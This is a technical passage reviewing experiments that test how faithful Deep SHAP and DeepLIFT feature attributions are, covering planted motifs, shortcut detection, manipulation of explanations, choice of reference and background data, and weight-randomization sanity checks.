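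In a timing test with 16 features, Kernel SHAP with 77 samples took only about 1.6 times as long as Deep SHAP, whose speed is the usual argument for using it. For a table with a dozen columns, there may therefore be little reason to accept Deep SHAP's errors. But 77 samples would be far too few for an image with hundreds of pixels.

ShapNets also differ from ordinary networks in that each module evaluates a small function on several mixtures of actual and reference values and subtracts the results. Deep SHAP's errors on a hospital's network could therefore be larger or much smaller than those in the table.

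### Two motifs planted in DNA

In the paper that introduced DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues created data for which they knew the right answer. They generated random DNA sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of a motif, a short pattern to which a particular protein binds. They used the motifs of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and the rest neither. They trained one network to recognise sequences with GATA1, with TAL1, and with both.

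When the network detects both motifs, each should receive credit. But in sequences containing both, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule at every layer occasionally gave a strong match to TAL1 a total score of zero or less. A network that detects whether both motifs are present can act like a minimum function, and Rescale gives all the credit for a minimum to the smaller input. Gradient × input and integrated gradients produced the same error. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected it.

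Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT, not Deep SHAP, but the shap library uses the same Rescale rule that missed the motif. A biologist who relied on the Rescale scores could have concluded that TAL1 played no part in a prediction that required it.

A low score for a planted motif is not always a mistake. When a sequence contained several copies of the TAL1 motif, RevealCancel divided the credit among them, so each copy scored lower than a single copy would, although the motif was just as important to the prediction.

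The main weakness of planted features is that the network may not use them. Chen and colleagues created a dataset with 60 features in groups of three, with a correlation of 0.99 between features in the same group. The target was the sum of one feature from each group, plus a little noise. A network that used a different feature from each group could still explain about 98% of the variation in the target. An attribution that credited those other features would be faithful to the network, but it would be judged wrong if compared with the features used to generate the target.

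This is less of a worry for the DNA simulation, because the random background letters carry no information about which motifs a sequence contains. A network might still respond to only part of a motif. Later experiments have dealt with the problem by testing whether the network uses the planted feature, or by controlling the feature's effect directly.

### Testing whether the network uses the signal

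In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to take shortcuts. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. In others, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

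To check whether the network had learned the shortcut, they then added the tag to images that it assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the tagged class. If more than 85% switched, they called the model "spurious". They called a model "normal" only if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and every class.

Adebayo and colleagues tested plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients at each ReLU) and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input). They did not test DeepLIFT or Deep SHAP. They used a standard image-similarity measure to compare each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. They treated scores above 0.75 as high, and pairs of random images scored close to zero.

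For the dog-breed networks, the maps from integrated gradients had a similarity of 0.79 to the ideal map when the model relied on the tag and 0.77 when it did not. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that these networks relied on it. The difference was larger for the hand X-rays, where the similarities were 0.67 and 0.46. Reliance on the blurred background was hard to detect with any of the methods, even for someone who knew what to look for.

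Integrated gradients produces false alarms even though it satisfies implementation invariance, so replacing DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer rules with a method that satisfies this axiom would not necessarily prevent false alarms. Deep SHAP might produce similar ones, since DeepLIFT often agrees closely with integrated gradients, but this would need to be tested.

### Disconnecting part of the image

Rao and colleagues designed a test in which some inputs could not affect the output. They arranged four photographs in a grid, passed each one through the network separately, and gave each its own final classifier. Only the top-left photograph could affect the top-left classifier, so any credit that an attribution for this classifier gave to the other three was wrong. They used the same class in the top-left and bottom-right photographs to catch methods that highlight every object of that class, whether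 or not the network used it.

Grad-CAM, which combines the activity of a late layer into a coarse map, made this error and highlighted both photographs. Plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients were almost perfect, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero. Rao and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT or Deep SHAP, but it follows from DeepLIFT's rules that Deep SHAP would also give a disconnected photograph no credit. DeepLIFT multiplies along each path through the network, and every path from such a photograph includes a weight of zero.

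Passing this test would provide little evidence about Deep SHAP's known weakness. In the earlier network that always outputs zero, Rescale gave both inputs credit because the connections were still there, although their effects cancelled. Rao and colleagues similarly point out that layer-wise relevance propagation could give credit to a disconnected region if the network were replaced with a suitable equivalent one.

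They also ran the test without disconnecting the photographs. Most backward-pass methods then spread positive credit across the whole grid, but these results are harder to judge. If two photographs show different breeds of dog, features of one may really increase the network's score for the other breed.

### Generating a patch that has no effect

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues tested Deep SHAP on a trained image classifier, starting with an image of random noise. They kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted the pixels in one patch until the network recognised some class, A. They then generated a second patch that made the network recognise another class, B, but barely changed the output for class A, whether or not the first patch was present. An explanation of class A should therefore give the second patch no credit.

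They repeated this for 1,000 images and measured the second patch's credit relative to the total. They also tested whether asking about a different class changed the explanation, using images with two patches (one for each class) and images with only one.

| Method | Credit for the patch with no effect | Overlap between explanations of two classes, two patches | Correlation between explanations of two classes, one patch |
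|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Gradient | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

Lower is better in every column. Deep SHAP did worst of the nine methods in the first column. In the last column, it gave nearly the same explanation for a class that the patch did not affect as for the class that the patch was made to produce. Extremal perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves a prediction, did best in the first two tests but not in the third. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that Deep SHAP's backward pass caused its poor results, because other gradient-based methods also did badly.

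Removing patches in this test still changed the relevant output by about 7% on average, so the patch was not perfectly neutral. A more serious problem is that a patch can have no effect as a whole even when its individual pixels do. Suppose a patch contains pixels p and q, a third pixel r lies elsewhere, and the output is p(1 − q)r. All three pixels change from 0 to 1. If p and q change together, the output stays at zero whatever r is, so the patch has no effect. But the exact Shapley values are 1/6 for p, −1/3 for q and 1/6 for r, which gives the patch a total of −1/6.

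Deep SHAP scores pixels rather than patches, so even a perfect estimate of the pixels' Shapley values could fail this test, and 1.03 is a poor measure of Deep SHAP's distance from the Shapley value. Scoring pixels does not explain why integrated gradients did so much better, since that method also scores individual pixels and gives the same three scores in this example. Whatever the cause, Deep SHAP's result is bad for someone who wants to know which object in an image produced a prediction.

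Khakzar and colleagues also generated pairs of patches that were each enough on their own to produce the full output, to test whether a method would credit both. Most methods, including Deep SHAP, did so to some extent. They advise caution about this result, because a method that credits everything will also credit both patches.

### Changing features inside a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP scores with measured effects. They applied a sparse autoencoder to GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The autoencoder represents the model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They trained a small network called a probe to judge from 116 of these features whether a film review was positive. They then used Deep SHAP to score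 how much each feature contributed to the probe's output.

To measure each feature's effect in a given sentence, they set that feature alone to zero inside GPT-2 and recorded how much the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. Among the features active in a sentence, the average rank correlation between Deep SHAP's scores and the measured effects was only 0.08 for size and 0.09 for direction.

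These figures are weaker evidence against Deep SHAP than they seem, because they compare two different systems. The scores explain the probe, while the effects come from GPT-2, which may not use a feature the way the probe does. Xie and Al-Moubayed also trained a linear probe, for which SHAP's scores are exact, and the correlations were still only 0.20 and 0.14. Deep SHAP's approximation therefore can't explain most of the gap. The word preference is also an imperfect measure. It moved in the expected direction 77% of the time when the researchers deleted a word such as "good" from a sentence, and 70% of the time when they added one.

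They also averaged each feature's score over 2,000 reviews and compared the averages with the effects of increasing each feature by a set amount. For Deep SHAP, the correlation was weak but statistically significant for size (0.28) and not distinguishable from zero for direction (−0.16).

The averages should be poor guides to direction for a mathematical reason. Swapping the actual input and the reference input leaves every Rescale multiplier the same but reverses the sign of every difference Δxᵢ, and so of every score. The reviews that Xie and Al-Moubayed explained came from the same collection as the 100 reviews in their background set. Over many pairs, the positive and negative scores therefore cancel, and each feature's expected average is zero. Whatever remains depends on chance differences between the two samples. Exact Shapley values have the same symmetry, so a better estimator would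 not have helped.

Xie and Al-Moubayed's warning about agreement between methods still holds despite these problems. The averaged scores from Deep SHAP and integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 0.62 with each other, much higher than the correlation of either with the measured effects. Agreement between two attribution methods does not show that either is right, since they may share a reference, a formula or a source of error.

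In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed knew which word had changed a sentence's sentiment because they had added or deleted it. They used the linear probe, so the results concern exact SHAP scores, not Deep SHAP. When a word was added, the scores were fairly good at identifying the features it had changed, reaching 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For deleted words, the figure was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that deleting the word may return a feature to roughly its reference value, where its score would be close to zero.

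### Removing the top-ranked features

Most networks have no planted features and too many inputs to compute exact Shapley values. For these networks, researchers often use a deletion test, in which they remove the highest-scoring features and measure how much the output changes. A larger change supposedly means a better attribution.

Shrikumar and colleagues ran a version of this test on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. To turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6, they erased up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, choosing those that DeepLIFT scored highest for the original digit relative to the target. They then measured the change in the log-odds between the two digits. Erasing the pixels chosen with RevealCancel changed the log-odds more than erasing those chosen with the other backward-pass methods, and using Rescale in some layers made the results worse.

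Wang and colleagues ran three tests of this kind on a ShapNet that classified digits, with DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP among the methods compared. The ShapNet's built-in explanations came first in two tests and second in the third. Chen and colleagues used the reverse procedure, replacing every feature with its mean and then restoring the features in order of their scores. They ran it on the dataset with groups of correlated features, using a model that combined a neural network with decision trees. Deep SHAP did slightly better than Kernel SHAP and another sampling method, even though those methods approach the exact Shapley values as the number of samples grows.

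Chen and colleagues suggest that the sampling methods did worse because of random noise. This is plausible, but Deep SHAP's errors may instead have happened to produce an order that does well on the deletion test. The test cannot separate these explanations because it measures only how much the output changes, and does not compare the attribution scores with known correct values.

The test can penalise correct scores when features are redundant. Suppose a model computes 3 × max(a, b) + c, where all three inputs are 1 and the reference is 0. The output is 4, and the exact Shapley values are 1.5 for a, 1.5 for b and 1 for c. Removing a, which ties with b for the top rank, changes nothing because b is still there. An attribution that wrongly ranked c first would lower the output to 3 and appear to be better. The correct ranking would look better only after b was also removed, which lowers the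 output to 1.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed feature. Painting part of a photograph black leaves a black shape, and Rao and colleagues point out that the network may respond to the shape or its position. They avoid this problem by cutting the network's connections to some photographs instead of changing the pixels.

Deletion tests also usually check only the order of the scores. In the single-unit example at the start of this section, Rescale and RevealCancel rank the four features in the same order as the Shapley values. All three would get the same result in a deletion test, although Rescale gives x₁ a score of 600 and the correct value is 400.

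## Experiments that change the input or the comparison data

Deletion tests alter an input enough to change the network's output. Other experiments keep the network fixed and either alter the input so slightly that the output barely changes, or keep the same input and change the comparison data. If the attribution scores still shift, the cause may be the network, DeepLIFT's rules or the comparison data.

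### Small changes to an image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for pairs of images that look alike and get the same label but have very different attributions. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, which Deep SHAP uses. Their main test used 512 photographs that a trained network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly. A program changed each image in 300 small steps chosen to alter its attribution, without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount, such as 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. From the versions that still had the original label, it kept the one whose attribution had changed most.

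One version of the attack lowered the scores of the top-ranked pixels, and another moved the centre of the highlighted area. A third moved the attribution to a region the attacker chose. In a photograph that the network correctly labelled a trailer truck, it shifted DeepLIFT's highlights to a cloud above the truck. The attacks did not significantly change the network's confidence.

Ghorbani and colleagues measured how much the scores changed in two ways: the rank correlation between the old and new scores, and how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The attacks lowered both measures much further than random changes did. But even randomly moving every pixel up or down by 8 steps left fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000 on average, for all three methods. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to attack.

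The attack results describe the worst case. They show that someone with access to the network can find a nearby input with a misleading attribution map, but not that a hospital scanner would ever produce such an input. The random result matters more for ordinary use because nobody chose the direction of the change. However, the overlap figure probably overstates the effect. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random changes left the overall shape of the attribution maps largely intact, while scores in small patches shifted. If credit moves between neighbouring pixels on the same truck, the overlap falls even though a reader would notice little difference.

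*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) similarly criticises ranking measures because they can penalise harmless changes. It also objects that researchers take altered images from work on fooling classifiers, so the results partly measure the network's own weakness to such attacks.

### Why the scores can move when the output does not

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as the same units stay on, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. When a unit switches on or off, the weights change abruptly but the output does not. Two nearly identical images can therefore have nearly the same output but very different gradients if a unit is on for one and off for the other.

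Images make such attacks easier because they contain many numbers. Suppose a unit has 150,000 inputs with weights of equal size, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. If an attacker moves every input by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the unit's sum, the sum rises by about 387ε. If each input moves by ε in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by only about ε. A deliberate attack can therefore do much more than noise of the same size. This advantage shrinks with fewer inputs, which fits the finding that attributions for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller photographs, were harder to disturb.

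For a single unit, the direction that changes the gradient fastest also changes the output fastest, so an attack that changes the explanation would also change the prediction. In deeper networks, the two directions differ. Ghorbani and colleagues compared them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and described them as orthogonal (at right angles).

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) attributes the problem to curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes from one input to the next. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tested this by training networks with less curvature. Rounding off the corner of the ReLU, penalising large weights and penalising curvature directly each made the explanations harder to manipulate.

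Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the network is fragile and the attribution methods are not broken. This argument defends the gradient well, because the gradient should change when the slope changes. It is weaker as a defence of DeepLIFT as an estimate of Shapley values. An example is the function ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1) with (0, 0) as the reference.

| Input | Output | Rescale scores | Exact Shapley values |
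|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 0 | 0, 0 | 4.95, −4.95 |
| (10.2, 10) | 0.1 | 5.1, −5 | 5.1, −5 |

Raising x₁ by 2% hardly changes the exact values, but it raises the Rescale score of x₁ from 0 to 5.1. At the first input, the unit is off for both the input and the reference, so its multiplier is 0. At the second, the unit's input is 0.1, compared with −0.1 at the reference, so its multiplier is 0.5. The instability comes from the Rescale rule, even though the unit does switch on between the two points, and RevealCancel would give the exact values at both.

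Ghorbani and colleagues did not calculate Shapley values, so it is unclear how much of the change in attributions they measured has this cause. They also used only one reference, a uniform image in the average colour. Deep SHAP averages over many references, which should soften such jumps, because the multiplier changes this quickly only for references that leave the unit close to its threshold. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves DeepLIFT's stability only away from the points where units switch.

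In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) report a variant of integrated gradients, a method related to DeepLIFT, that was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method they tested. They did not test DeepLIFT itself. Raising an adjustable setting in their method spreads credit more evenly over the features, which makes the scores steadier but less useful for telling important features from unimportant ones.

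### Adding a constant to every input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then copied the network, subtracted 1 from every pixel of the copy's input images, and adjusted the constants in the copy's first layer so that every unit had the same value as in the original. The two networks had identical weights, gradients and predictions.

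In a one-pixel example, the original network computes 2x, so a pixel of 0.8 gives an output of 1.6. The copy receives the pixel shifted to −0.2 and computes 2x + 2, which also gives 1.6. With a reference of zero, the pixel's score is 1.6 in the original but −0.4 in the copy, because zero means black in the original and white in the copy. Changing the copy's reference to −1, which means black in the new coding, restores the score of 1.6.

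In the experiment, gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a zero reference gave different maps for the two networks, but integrated gradients with a black image as the reference gave identical maps. Kindermans and colleagues then replaced the constant shift with a checkered pattern and compensated for it in the same way. Integrated gradients failed with every reference they tried, and the checks appeared in its maps.

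They did not test DeepLIFT or Deep SHAP, but the results follow from DeepLIFT's rules, which use only differences from the reference run. If the reference receives the same shift as the input, every difference stays the same, whether the shift is uniform or checkered. Deep SHAP with a background set of training images therefore passes both tests, provided the images go through the same processing as the input. DeepLIFT with a fixed reference of zero, the default in Captum, fails both. An engineer who recodes the pixels could therefore change the effective reference image without editing the explanation code.

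### Changing the reference

In their 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues examined how an all-zero reference affects the scores of ordinary photographs. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 to an accuracy of 75.56% and scored the same images against zero and against 1,000 randomly chosen training images. Dark regions received little credit against zero, even where they were part of the pictured object, but some of those regions received substantial credit against the training images.

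Their 2022 paper sorted the pixels by brightness and found the same pattern, although dark pixels were common in the images. The cause is the black reference, against which any black pixel scores zero, and not the Rescale rule, since integrated gradients and a sampling-based Shapley estimator showed the pattern too. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* describes the underlying ambiguity, which is that the reference value stands for a missing feature but can also occur in a real input.

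Zero is the correct Shapley value for a black pixel when the reference is a black image, although Chen and colleagues call the low scores a bias. A black image is a poor reference for finding which parts of a photograph matter. The new scores look more sensible, but Chen and colleagues judged this by eye and did not check whether the network depended on the dark regions.

In *A-FMI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared black, white and random references on a larger image network. The maps from DeepLIFT and integrated gradients depended strongly on the reference, while those from their own method hardly changed. They present this stability as an advantage, but exact Shapley values also depend on the reference, so a method whose maps hardly change with it cannot be estimating those values accurately in general.

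The 2019 paper also includes an earlier version of the mortality comparison, for a 67-year-old man. Age and sex dominated his scores when he was compared with the general population, as they did for the 74-year-old in the 2022 paper. Neither was important when he was compared with men over 60, and Chen and colleagues remark that he might have no cause for concern.

Both sets of scores can be correct. Suppose a linear model adds 0.1 to the log-odds of death for each year of age. A 67-year-old man gets +2 for age when compared with people whose average age is 47, but −0.1 when compared with men whose average age is 68. The first score helps explain why his risk is higher than most people's, and the second helps explain why it differs from his peers'. A doctor who wants to know whether he is unusually ill for his age needs the second comparison.

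In their 2022 paper, Chen and colleagues tested whether attributions improve when the background matches the question. They replaced older men's top-ranked features with the average values for older men and recorded how the output changed. Scores computed with a background of older men identified influential features much better than scores computed with a general-population background. This result is to be expected, because the test used the same comparison group as the better-performing scores. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing such groups by clustering people on meaningful features they cannot change, such as age and sex.

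In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) applied Deep SHAP with four references to a climate network. The network takes a simulated map of one year's temperatures and estimates the global average temperature without natural year-to-year variation. Its estimate for 2022 was 15.4°C.

| Reference | Output for the reference | Sum of the scores | Regions with the most credit |
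|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero map | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Mainly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Mid-latitude land and ocean, including the Himalayas |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America and the northern and southern oceans |

The Himalayas are among the most important regions for explaining why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, but not for explaining why the Earth is warmer than 0°C. Few climate scientists would ask the second question, and the network never saw an all-zero map in training. Yet zero is a common choice of reference, and some methods impose it implicitly.

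Integrated gradients gave almost the same maps as Deep SHAP for each reference. The reference therefore mattered far more than the method in this experiment, probably because the network was small and its task nearly linear, as Mamalakis and colleagues suggest. Comparing two attribution methods requires giving both the same reference, because otherwise a difference caused by the references will look like a disagreement between the methods.

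### Changing the mix of patients

A background set can also change what the attributions measure without the user noticing. In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) used Deep SHAP on a network that predicts hospital deaths from 21 measurements. They compared a background set with the original data's death rate of 8.8% to one in which half the patients had died.

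The most and least important features stayed much the same, while others changed rank. Liu and colleagues had marked 14 patients' scores as abnormal because the scores went against the general trend, such as a low score for an old patient's age. With the balanced background, 11 of these disappeared from the plot. Liu and colleagues treat this as a reduction in noise, but a score that goes against the trend may correctly reflect how the network combines that patient's measurements. The balanced set also compares each patient with a population in which death is almost six times as common.

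They then balanced the group of patients being explained, and two more abnormal points disappeared. Deep SHAP scores each patient separately once the background is fixed, so this step could change only which patients the plot showed and how it coloured them. Finally, they trained new networks on the top-ranked features alone, and the features from the balanced rankings gave better predictions. This comparison can help choose which measurements to collect, but it doesn't test whether the scores describe the original network.

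### Redrawing the background set at random

Users usually draw the background set at random from the training data, so two analysts with the same network and the same patient can get different scores. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (*An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, 2022) measured this variation for the shap library's DeepExplainer. They trained a small network on 31,442 intensive-care records to predict death and explained its predictions for another 13,476. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 different background sets.

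They ranked the features by total absolute score over all explained patients, then compared every pair of rankings. One measure divides each ranking into quarters and records how much the features in corresponding quarters overlap. A stricter measure records whether the same features appear next to each other in the same order. Both have a maximum of 1.

| Background size | Variance of the age score, summed over patients | Same features in each quarter | Same order |
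|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 153.31 | 0.868 | 0.432 |
| 500 | 22.16 | 0.904 | 0.557 |
| 1,000 | 11.21 | 0.924 | 0.644 |

Spread over 13,476 patients, the variances mean that the size of one patient's age score typically fluctuates by about 0.11 with 100 samples and 0.03 with 1,000. A fluctuation of 0.11 is large because the scores explain a probability between 0 and 1. The rankings were most stable for the most and least important features and least stable for those in the middle.

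Yuan and colleagues advise using as large a background set as computing resources allow, even the whole training set. They studied one network and one dataset, so other cases may need more or fewer than 1,000 samples. *The Attribution Impossibility* tested Kernel SHAP on another network, redrawing the background 20 times. The share of feature pairs with unstable order fell from 11% with 50 background samples to 4% with 200.

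Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, studied the problem on a larger scale with Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP, another query-only estimator, but did not test Deep SHAP. They used five types of model, including two kinds of neural network, on four datasets covering credit, income and diabetes. In one set of runs, they kept the trained model and redrew a background of 100 records five times. In another, they kept the explainer's settings and retrained the model from different random starts. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, while rerunning the explainer caused more on the two large ones.

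The most unstable case was a transformer network that predicted serious late payment from ten features. When Hwang and colleagues reran Kernel SHAP on the same trained network, the top three features changed in 49% of comparisons between runs, and the top feature changed in 42.9%. On the two small datasets, the top feature changed in only 4.4% and 5.9% of comparisons. Using a background of 1,600 records reduced how often the transformer's top three features changed from 49% to 19%.

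The ranks changed even though the scores themselves changed little. The overall distance between two lists of scores almost never exceeded the level that Hwang and colleagues had set for random disagreement. When several features have similar scores, a small shift is enough to reorder them. Confident predictions were also affected. For one loan applicant with a 94% predicted probability of being a bad risk, two runs gave top-three lists with no feature in common.

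The late-payment results are relevant to Deep SHAP even though it was not tested. Ten features give 1,024 subsets, and Kernel SHAP had a large enough budget to evaluate them all. The disagreement should therefore come only from redrawing the background, which changed the exact Shapley values. Deep SHAP estimates those values, so even a perfect version would have given different rankings. The loan applicant's data had 16 features, and Kernel SHAP also sampled the subsets, which adds noise that Deep SHAP does not have.

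Hwang and colleagues also replaced the random records with cluster centres, which summarise the training data. The scores then changed little between runs, but they often differed from the scores for the full training set. For a decision tree on the late-payment data, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons using cluster centres and 6% of those using random records.

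With a fixed background set, Deep SHAP does the same arithmetic on every run, so it has no sampling noise. Chen and colleagues stress this advantage over sampling methods in their 2019 paper. But repeating the run cannot reveal the bias that Chen and colleagues describe in their 2022 survey. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4) at (3, 2), for example, Deep SHAP returns the same inexact scores every time. Saving the random seed that selects the background lets a colleague reproduce the scores, but another seed might have put a different feature first.

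## Experiments that scramble the network's weights

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers erases what it learned in training. If its attributions stay the same afterwards, they cannot have described what the network had learned.

This failure is easy to miss in images. An edge detector is a simple program that traces outlines without using a network, but its outline of a bird can look like an explanation of why a network classified the image as a bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some attribution methods produced maps strikingly similar to an edge detector's.

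### Randomizing from the output down

The researchers' main test randomizes the weights in a cascade, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down one layer at a time until the whole network is random. At each stage, they compared the new attribution map with the original. They used 17 steps for Inception v3, a large image network, and also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

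Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) later found a bug in the 2018 code that had kept these two methods' maps identical when the early layers changed. Guided backpropagation still failed in their own tests because its maps stayed the same after they randomized the last layer.

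The results for gradient × input and integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of the bird remained visible after many randomization steps, and the rank correlation between the scores' absolute values stayed high. But when the signs were included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

A second test trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Gradient maps changed substantially, but the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input changed mainly in sign and still showed the digit. An analyst could therefore have mistaken them for explanations of a properly trained network.

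Adebayo and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT or any version of SHAP, but they grouped DeepLIFT with methods that approximate gradient × input. DeepLIFT is identical to gradient × input for a ReLU network without bias terms if the reference is zero. Every unit is then zero in the reference run, so the Rescale multiplier for a unit with input u is max(0, u)/u. Like the ReLU's gradient, this is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. Deep SHAP with a background of real images does not meet these conditions, but it also multiplies each input's multiplier by that input's difference from the reference.

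### The part of the score that ignores the weights

That difference doesn't depend on the network's weights. In *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier version of the 2018 results, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed how much this can affect the test. They had helped invent integrated gradients, one of the criticized methods.

About 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, so they get an attribution of zero when the reference is also black. Two attribution maps therefore agree on most of the image whatever the network's weights are. Sundararajan and Taly found that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they are both zero in the same half of their positions.

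With black pixels excluded, the correlation between the scores' absolute values fell to about 0.4 once the output layer's weights were randomized. It fell no further because the scores were roughly the pixel values times random numbers, and the absolute values of two such lists have an average correlation of 0.42. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero.

The same calculation applies to DeepLIFT, and the problem also affects data other than images. Suppose one of a patient's readings is 50 times as far from its reference value as any other. That reading will get the largest score unless its multiplier is less than about a fiftieth of another reading's. It may therefore rank first both before and after someone randomizes the network.

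Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran the cascade on DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP using Inception. They plotted only the multipliers, without the differences from the reference. The maps for both methods visibly changed as the weights became random, which is direct evidence that Deep SHAP's backward pass depends on the learned weights. However, the researchers judged the change by eye, and users normally see the full scores rather than the multipliers alone.

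Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the effect of multiplying by the difference between the input and the baseline only for integrated gradients. On images, the map produced after randomization was almost twice as similar to the original with the multiplication as without it. For a language model that classified film reviews, the attributions changed after randomization both with and without the multiplication. The researchers explain that each word enters the network as a long list of numbers, and adding up the scores over that list cancels much of the multiplication's effect. They recommend comparing explanations with and without the multiplication.

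### Why other backward-pass methods ignore the later layers

Sixt and colleagues tested a larger group of methods that replace the gradient with their own rules for passing credit backward. The group included guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. They used 200 images for each of three networks, a small one with six layers and the larger VGG-16 and ResNet-50. DeepLIFT was the only one of these methods whose explanations depended on the later layers.

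The failing methods had a serious practical fault. The last layer decides which class the network predicts, yet their maps barely changed with the class being explained. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one common form of layer-wise relevance propagation gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class and a random class, and found that the failing methods' maps had a structural similarity close to 1, the maximum. For the remaining methods, including DeepLIFT, the similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8.

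The form of layer-wise relevance propagation that failed on the cat and dog passes back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the credits by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its credit to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. The table shows where the credit ends up if it all starts at one unit, and what happens if one of the two 40% shares becomes negative.

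| Shares | Layers passed | Credit starting at the first unit | Credit starting at the second unit | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.92 |
| All positive | 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 | 0.9999 |
| One negative | 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | −0.4, 0.6 | 0 |
| One negative | 3 | −0.072, 0.368 | −0.368, −0.072 | 0 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and is 1 if one is a positive multiple of the other. Three layers with positive shares are enough to make the two results almost identical. If the first unit stood for "cat" and the second for "dog", the explanation would then hardly depend on which class the user asked about. If one share is negative, the two results stay at right angles.

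Sixt and colleagues prove the general result that the product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1 as the number of layers grows. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting list into a multiple of the same list. The proof excludes some special cases, such as matrices that approach a matrix with two columns at right angles. In a simulation with layer sizes like those of VGG-16, the product of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast.

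One experiment on real networks replaced the credits at a late layer with two lists of random numbers and passed both back toward the input. The cosine similarity between the two at each layer, a measure called cosine similarity convergence, reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the methods, but not for DeepLIFT or for the form of layer-wise relevance propagation that is equivalent to gradient × input. Even in a six-layer network, the method that passes back only positive contributions had a median above 0.999999.

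DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because its rule for weighted sums uses both positive and negative weights. When it tracks positive and negative changes separately, a negative weight moves credit from one group to the other. Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing that exchange, so that the positive and negative parts each had their own chain of matrices. The altered DeepLIFT converged about as fast as the worst methods.

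The same reasoning should apply to Deep SHAP, which Sixt and colleagues did not test, because its backward pass also keeps the negative weights. But negative entries do not guarantee that a method will avoid converging, since some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation include them and still converged. The case for DeepLIFT therefore depends on the measurements as well as the theory.

### Can attributions reveal a defective network?

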